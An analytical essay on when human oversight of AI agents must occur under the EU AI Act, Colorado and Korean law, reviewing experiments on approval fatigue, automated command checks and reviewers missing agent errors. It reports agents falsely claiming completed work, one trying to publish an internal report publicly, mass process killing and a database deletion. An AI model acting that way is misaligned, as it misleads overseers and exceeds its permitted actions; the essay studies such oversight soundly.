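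Colorado law provides for human review after the decision. The legislature repealed the state's 2024 AI Act before it applied, and the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. If software materially influenced an adverse outcome, the person affected, such as a rejected job applicant, may request "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. The employer must provide it "to the extent commercially reasonable".

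Under the Act, the reviewer must have authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, be trained for the task, and not default to the software's output. The Act sets no deadline for the review. The employer has 30 days after the decision to explain the software's role and the applicant's rights. In the running example, the employer could meet that deadline and still tell the 45 foreign graduates about their right to review weeks after the last interview place was filled.

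Involving people earlier in the process doesn't necessarily remove the later right. In an example from draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published in August, two people reviewed a promotion decision, but the employer must still tell the unsuccessful employee about the software and her rights. Under an interim draft of 6 October, an output is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome agrees with it. The employer can rebut this with evidence from the time, such as evidence that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption applies even to a careful reviewer who happens to agree with the software.

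The rules were still an interim draft at the hearing on 26 October, although the attorney general must adopt final ones by 1 January. A legal challenge by x.AI, pending in May, could delay the law's start, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses to provide for human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes recruitment and loan screening. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, Article 34 of the Korean law doesn't specify whether that supervision must take place before, during or after a decision. It also lacks the EU Act's list of abilities that overseers must have, so it has no express stop function to support an argument for live control.

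### Which way the silence points

The trading rules are the strongest support for the view that legislators explicitly require live control when they want it. They specify who must watch, during which hours, and how quickly alerts must arrive. The PNR and Platform Work Directives just as explicitly require a human step before anyone is affected, and Article 14(5) of the AI Act does the same for biometric matches. Given these explicit requirements, it is hard to read the rest of Article 14 as implicitly requiring a recruiter to be on duty all night.

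Supporters of the strict reading can point out that legislators also provide for later review explicitly, and usually in addition to earlier control. In trading, next-day alerts supplement live monitoring, and a suspended driver's right to review supplements a human decision. On this argument, an employer cannot treat Article 14's silence as permission to replace all earlier control with a later review of the log.

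The word "usually" is an important qualification there. The DSA lets software remove posts with no human involved until someone complains. Colorado does the same for job rejections, and California lets many businesses offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. Together, the examples favour the flexible reading of Article 14, at least on whether someone must be present throughout. They give less support to an employer that wants to rely on review alone regardless of the stakes. In the EU examples, a human is involved earlier where a market could be disrupted in seconds, where police may act against a passenger, or where a driver loses income at once. This fits the residual-risk approach of Nannini and colleagues.

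Neither argument affects the stop function, because Article 14(4)(e) expressly mentions it. The text is not silent on the point, and a provider cannot rely on other laws to justify leaving the function out.

The Platform Work Directive deserves the most weight because the same EU institutions adopted it in October 2024, four months after the AI Act. Its Article 10 explicitly covers human oversight, and includes both the evaluation every two years and the requirement that a human make decisions on accounts. So EU legislators described a purely retrospective evaluation as part of human oversight, and added a separate sentence where they wanted a person to decide first. But the two laws came out of separate negotiations, and "human oversight" need not mean the same in both.

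### Why the comparison proves less than it seems to

The regulation in the trading example is more specific than the law above it. Each of its articles on monitoring and controls refers back to Article 17(1) of MiFID II, the 2014 directive on financial markets, which requires effective risk controls and "properly monitored" systems but doesn't mention real time, five seconds or a kill function. The Commission added those in the delegated regulation in 2016. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from the directive's silence in 2014 that legislators did not want live monitoring.

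Article 14 may be at the same stage. The details could still come from the standard on human oversight that CEN and CENELEC are drafting, or from the Commission's guidelines. The parallel is incomplete, because the delegated regulation binds every firm it covers, whereas companies need not follow a harmonised standard and the guidelines will not bind courts. But it weakens the argument that legislators' failure to mention live control means they rejected it.

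The laws also apply to different parties. Those on trading, air passengers and platform work set out what an organisation's own staff must do. Article 14 mainly applies to the provider, which cannot decide whether its customer has staff on duty at night. Article 26 is closer to those laws because it covers the employer's conduct. The lack of a rule on timing is more significant there, since that article would have been the obvious place to require someone to be on watch.

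Another possible reason Article 14 doesn't specify when the human must act is that it covers so many uses. A trading rule can specify five seconds because all the firms it covers do similar things. Article 14 has to work for CV screening, exam marking, border control and safety software in electricity grids, and no single moment would suit them all. South Korea's Act is similarly broad and doesn't specify a time either. The American rules show what a legislature might choose, but the Court of Justice has no reason to interpret an EU regulation in light of a Colorado statute.

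The sector laws apply alongside the AI Act. Once national law implements the Directive, a delivery platform that uses a high-risk agent to manage couriers will need a human decision before it suspends anyone, even if a check the next morning would have satisfied Article 14. The dispute about Article 14 therefore matters most where no other law specifies when the human must act. In ordinary recruitment in the EU, only Article 22 of the GDPR comes close to specifying this.

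## How well people catch errors during and after an agent's work

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't specify when a person must act, but it requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. Oversight that rarely catches errors is hard to call effective, whenever it happens, so experiments on overseers are relevant to the legal question. They can't settle it, because experiments can't show what legislators meant by "effectively", and many of the newest ones test programmers rather than people who use high-risk systems, such as recruiters.

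The EDPS calls oversight effective if human involvement has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing or mitigating harm. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, similarly require oversight to reliably reduce the risks of using the system. Neither definition mentions timing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes controls that exist in documents, controls that researchers observe during an action, and controls that change an outcome. A recruiter who sits at the dashboard all night and notices nothing is a control in operation that changes no outcome.

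### The assumption that people can do it

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight. He concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. The vast majority of the research he reviewed suggested that people can't do so reliably. He also argued that such policies do harm by making flawed systems look safe and letting agencies shift the blame to front-line staff. He would require an agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before it adopts an algorithm.

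Green limits his claim to human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a prediction or decision, such as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. His evidence therefore counts mainly against relying on a person to approve outputs one at a time. It has little bearing on a recruiter who reviews a whole night's rejections at 09:00, though his demand for evidence applies to her as well.

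*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* later described the research as mixed. Training overseers or showing them the system's confidence helped in some studies but not in others. For certain tasks, people and systems together decided more accurately when the person could choose only from a short list of options the system proposed.

### Recruiters who receive biased advice

The experiment closest to the recruitment example comes from the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game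 that measured how much borrowed money they returned. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

Of these professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 474 received advice from "fair" software that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 from "generic" software that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the two programs equally often, in 55% of cases. Human oversight didn't prevent the generic software's discrimination. The fair software reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and some professionals overrode it to suit their own preferences.

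Someone choosing between two applicants by tossing a coin would agree with the software about half the time, so the 55% doesn't show blind obedience. The more troubling result is that the professionals didn't treat biased advice differently from fair advice, although the researchers had told them that the generic program could lead them to discriminate, and the screen displayed the grade it gave for gender and nationality. A software company therefore shouldn't assume that a warning is enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* reaches the same view on legal grounds, interpreting Article 14 as requiring measures that actually make automation bias less likely.

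These professionals made the decisions themselves, before anything took effect. If they had done so at work, with the necessary authority and information, an employer could plausibly have called it meaningful human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR. But they did not prevent the discrimination, so a recruiter who acts early enough for the GDPR may still not provide the effective oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act requires.

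EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission service, concludes from the result that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. But the experiment didn't test later review, so it doesn't show whether someone who compared all the choices together would have noticed the bias. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. An employer could include that guidance in the limits it sets in advance.

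A newer American experiment had a similar result. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, researchers at the University of Washington had 528 people screen applicants for 16 kinds of job with simulated AI recommendations. The participants' choices mirrored the racial bias in the recommendations, even when the bias was moderate.

### Misses, false alarms and suspicion

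Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, to oversight, where the signal is a fault in an output. If an output is faulty, the overseer either catches the fault (a hit) or misses it. If it is sound, she either accepts it or raises a false alarm.

Two things determine how often each of these happens. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other models' work, calls them sensitivity and criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the overseer distinguishes faulty outputs from sound ones. The criterion, c, is her response threshold, meaning how much evidence of a problem she needs before she objects. If H is the hit rate and F the false alarm rate, the standard formulas are:

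d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. A negative c means the overseer is quick to object.

Suppose that 45 of the agent's 320 rejections are wrong and the other 275 are sound. Three recruiters who are equally good at telling them apart, each with a d′ of about 1.68, could still produce very different results:

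| Recruiter | Wrong rejections caught (of 45) | Sound rejections queried (of 275) | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | about 23 (50%) | about 13 (5%) | 0.84 |
| Neutral | 36 (80%) | 55 (20%) | 0 |
| Suspicious | about 43 (95%) | about 133 (48%) | −0.80 |

An employer that tells its recruiter to be more careful may only move her to a lower row of this table, where she catches more errors but also reopens more sound decisions. To raise her sensitivity, the employer would have to give her information that helps her tell wrong rejections from right ones, such as a list of everyone the agent marked down for a foreign degree.

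The best threshold also depends on when the recruiter acts. At 09:00, a false alarm takes her a few minutes to check a file. At 02:01, it halts the run for every applicant, so a recruiter monitoring the run live has reason to wait for stronger evidence and will miss more errors. If the agent holds its rejections for approval, a false alarm delays one candidate's answer, while a missed error means a candidate is wrongly rejected.

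The Act may push software companies towards the bottom row. *Automation bias in the AI Act* notes that Article 14(4)(b) mentions only the danger of relying on a system too much, which gives providers a reason to encourage overseers to overcorrect. The paper accepts that this may suit the aim of reducing risk, but warns that systematic overcorrection would itself be a bias against AI outputs.

### Approving one action after another

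Prior approval keeps an agent from acting until a person agrees, but people can approve dangerous actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of prior approval, though its publisher, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the coding agent tested. The agent used to ask users for permission before running many commands. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with it and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

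Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. According to the company's figures, adding the testers' refusals would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six of the 116 that the check missed. That is about 5%, lower than the testers' rate across all the commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, so nobody can tell whether the fall from 17% to 5% happened because testers were worse at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones or because they were less willing to object. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agrees that constant requests wear people down, but notes that the automatic check still let 11% of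 the dangerous commands through.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans for a whole task. These figures don't directly measure how well people catch errors, since most commands are presumably harmless and a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else. Still, the contrast suggests that people think harder about one substantial question than about a long series of small ones. A recruiter might do more good by examining the agent's proposed criteria and shortlist than by clicking through 320 rejections.

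Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, so an automatic check can't replace a human overseer, but it can reduce the risk left for that person to handle. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Watching and interrupting

Many users of coding agents have already stopped approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions and found that people who had used the coding agent fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for newer users. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on several plans.

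Anthropic reads the February figures as a move from approving everything to monitoring and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but an interruption shows only that someone was paying attention at that moment, not how many errors passed unnoticed. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The typical turn lasts only about 45 seconds, so a user can wait for the result, but few people will watch a recruitment agent work through the night.

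In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers oversaw agents by setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. The study did not measure how many errors they caught.

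*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) measured how many errors a person caught while working live with a team of AI agents on three experiments. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that one group of agents introduced. Some of the other errors were still corrected, because the agents often found mistakes themselves from code and logs. The person contributed a different check, on whether the results made physical sense. Live human involvement was therefore useful, but it fell far short of catching every error.

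### Examining finished work

Reviewers don't reliably catch errors either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six tasks each to do with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

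Several details bear on how an employer might organise a review:

- **Time:** participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.
- **Expertise:** the resolution rate was 17% for beginners and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.
- **Feedback:** the rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Practice may also have contributed.
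- **Fading alertness:** when a hidden defect came straight after a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24. With one correct task in between, they caught 1 of 11, though these numbers are small.

Article 26 requires an overseer with the necessary competence, and the results on expertise suggest that the employer should choose someone who knows recruitment over someone who knows only the software. The study also found that people who caught defects spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A record of clicks is therefore weak evidence that somebody reviewed a decision properly.

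Participants checked the code after the agent had finished but before they handed it over. The results therefore apply to a recruiter who reads finished rejections, whether or not the agent has already sent them. Sending them changes how much she can still do about any errors she finds.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first study, participants could watch the agent and take over at any time while it ran several tasks at once. One task was to compare the cost of annual aquarium passes with that of daily tickets, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right total.

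In the last study, participants returned to completed tasks and used the agent's log to judge its answers, half of which were wrong. They judged 73% of all answers correctly with the ordinary log and 77% with a redesigned one that listed requirements and the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either log. The whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, where people judged a correct answer to be wrong, which fell from two to none. People who missed an error were also more confident with the redesigned log, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. An employer could easily mistake such a log for better oversight because reviewers work faster and feel more confident with it.

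*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) documents agents falsely reporting that they had completed work, so reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they must assess agents in real time. The experiments support the claim about reviewing outputs, but they don't support real-time assessment as a way to catch errors reliably, because people who supervised live also missed many. The better reason to step in early is that some errors cause harm immediately.

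### Explaining a failure and preventing one

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) directly compared live oversight with later review by giving the same AI models the same failures in both conditions. The models oversaw other AI agents carrying out office tasks such as refunds and stock corrections. In the review condition, a model read a complete run, learned that it had failed, and could replace one action at any step. In the live condition, it saw each irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one, without knowing whether the run would fail.

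The researchers then restored the simulated office to its state just before the chosen step and let the agent continue. A correction scored well if the agent succeeded more often with it than when repeating its original action from the same point. This comparison subtracts any success that came just from trying again.

The model GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards but the weakest of five models at preventing them live. Its two scores differed by 14.5 percentage points on the same runs. Skill at explaining failures can therefore be a poor guide to skill at preventing them. If the same is true of people, an employer shouldn't assume that its best reviewer would be good at supervising live work, or the reverse.

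The models in the review condition had an advantage over the recruiter at 09:00 because they knew that something had gone wrong, while she has to find out which of the 320 rejections are mistakes. There seems to be no comparable experiment with people, and so no direct evidence on whether they catch more errors live or afterwards.

### Errors that are obvious and already done

Some mistakes by agents take no skill to notice. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the software company Replit that erased databases as an example of a large-scale incident in live operation. Anyone who opens an empty database the next morning will see the problem, but seeing it then helps only if a usable copy of the data exists.

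Anthropic describes two of its own cases in which the automatic check acted in time. In one, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Without the check, a reviewer reading the log in the morning would probably have spotted both, but by then outsiders could have copied the report and the interrupted jobs would have lost hours of work.

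Such actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million actions by agents using its models were irreversible. The estimate is rough, because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic could see only part of the systems involved. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an e-mail to a customer, and the recruitment agent does something very similar 320 times in one night.

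### What a day's oversight costs

Suppose an agent takes 1,200 actions a day, of which 20 are faulty. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all 1,200 for approval would take 10 hours. If approvers performed like Anthropic's testers, they would stop about three of the 20 faulty actions. At the rate the testers reached late in their sessions, they would stop only one.

Reviewing a random 5% of the actions, which is 60, takes half an hour. The sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20 faulty actions, all of which have already taken effect. If the reviewer recognises 54% of the errors she sees, as people did with the browser agent's log, her chance of noticing at least one falls to about 42%. Those people took nearly four minutes per answer, and at that pace reviewing the 60 actions would take almost four hours. These rates come from different tasks and won't carry over exactly,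 but they show that neither method is as effective as one would expect from the amount of review scheduled.

Finding one fault can help a reviewer find others if they share a cause. Once the recruiter finds one foreign graduate whom the agent wrongly rejected, she can search for the other 44. If the 20 faults are unrelated, finding one doesn't help the reviewer find the other 19.

The evidence is strongest against asking a person to approve every action, because attention declines with repetition, and against briefly reviewing decisions that nobody can undo. It gives less reason to doubt live intervention by someone who is watching, but usage data and ordinary working hours suggest that nobody is likely to watch a long run from start to finish. Limits set in advance have the least direct evidence. The automatic check shows that software can enforce a ban on dangerous commands fairly well,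 but enforcing a fair comparison of two careers is much harder.

Combining approval beforehand with review afterward makes better use of people's time. If only 0.8% of the 1,200 actions were irreversible, a person could approve those ten in about five minutes and spend the rest of an hour reviewing others. The recruitment agent has far more actions that need approval. Its 320 rejections would take 2 hours and 40 minutes at 30 seconds each, and checking each file properly would take longer.

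Adding another check helps only if it catches errors the existing checks miss. The testers added almost nothing to Anthropic's automatic check because they reviewed the same commands less carefully, whereas the person in the X-ray experiments looked at something the agents tended to overlook. So if software already prevents the recruitment agent from sending anything without permission, the recruiter should spend her morning comparing how often the agent rejects similarly qualified applicants with foreign and domestic degrees. Planting a few wrong rejections, as in the compliance test described earlier, would show how many she catches.
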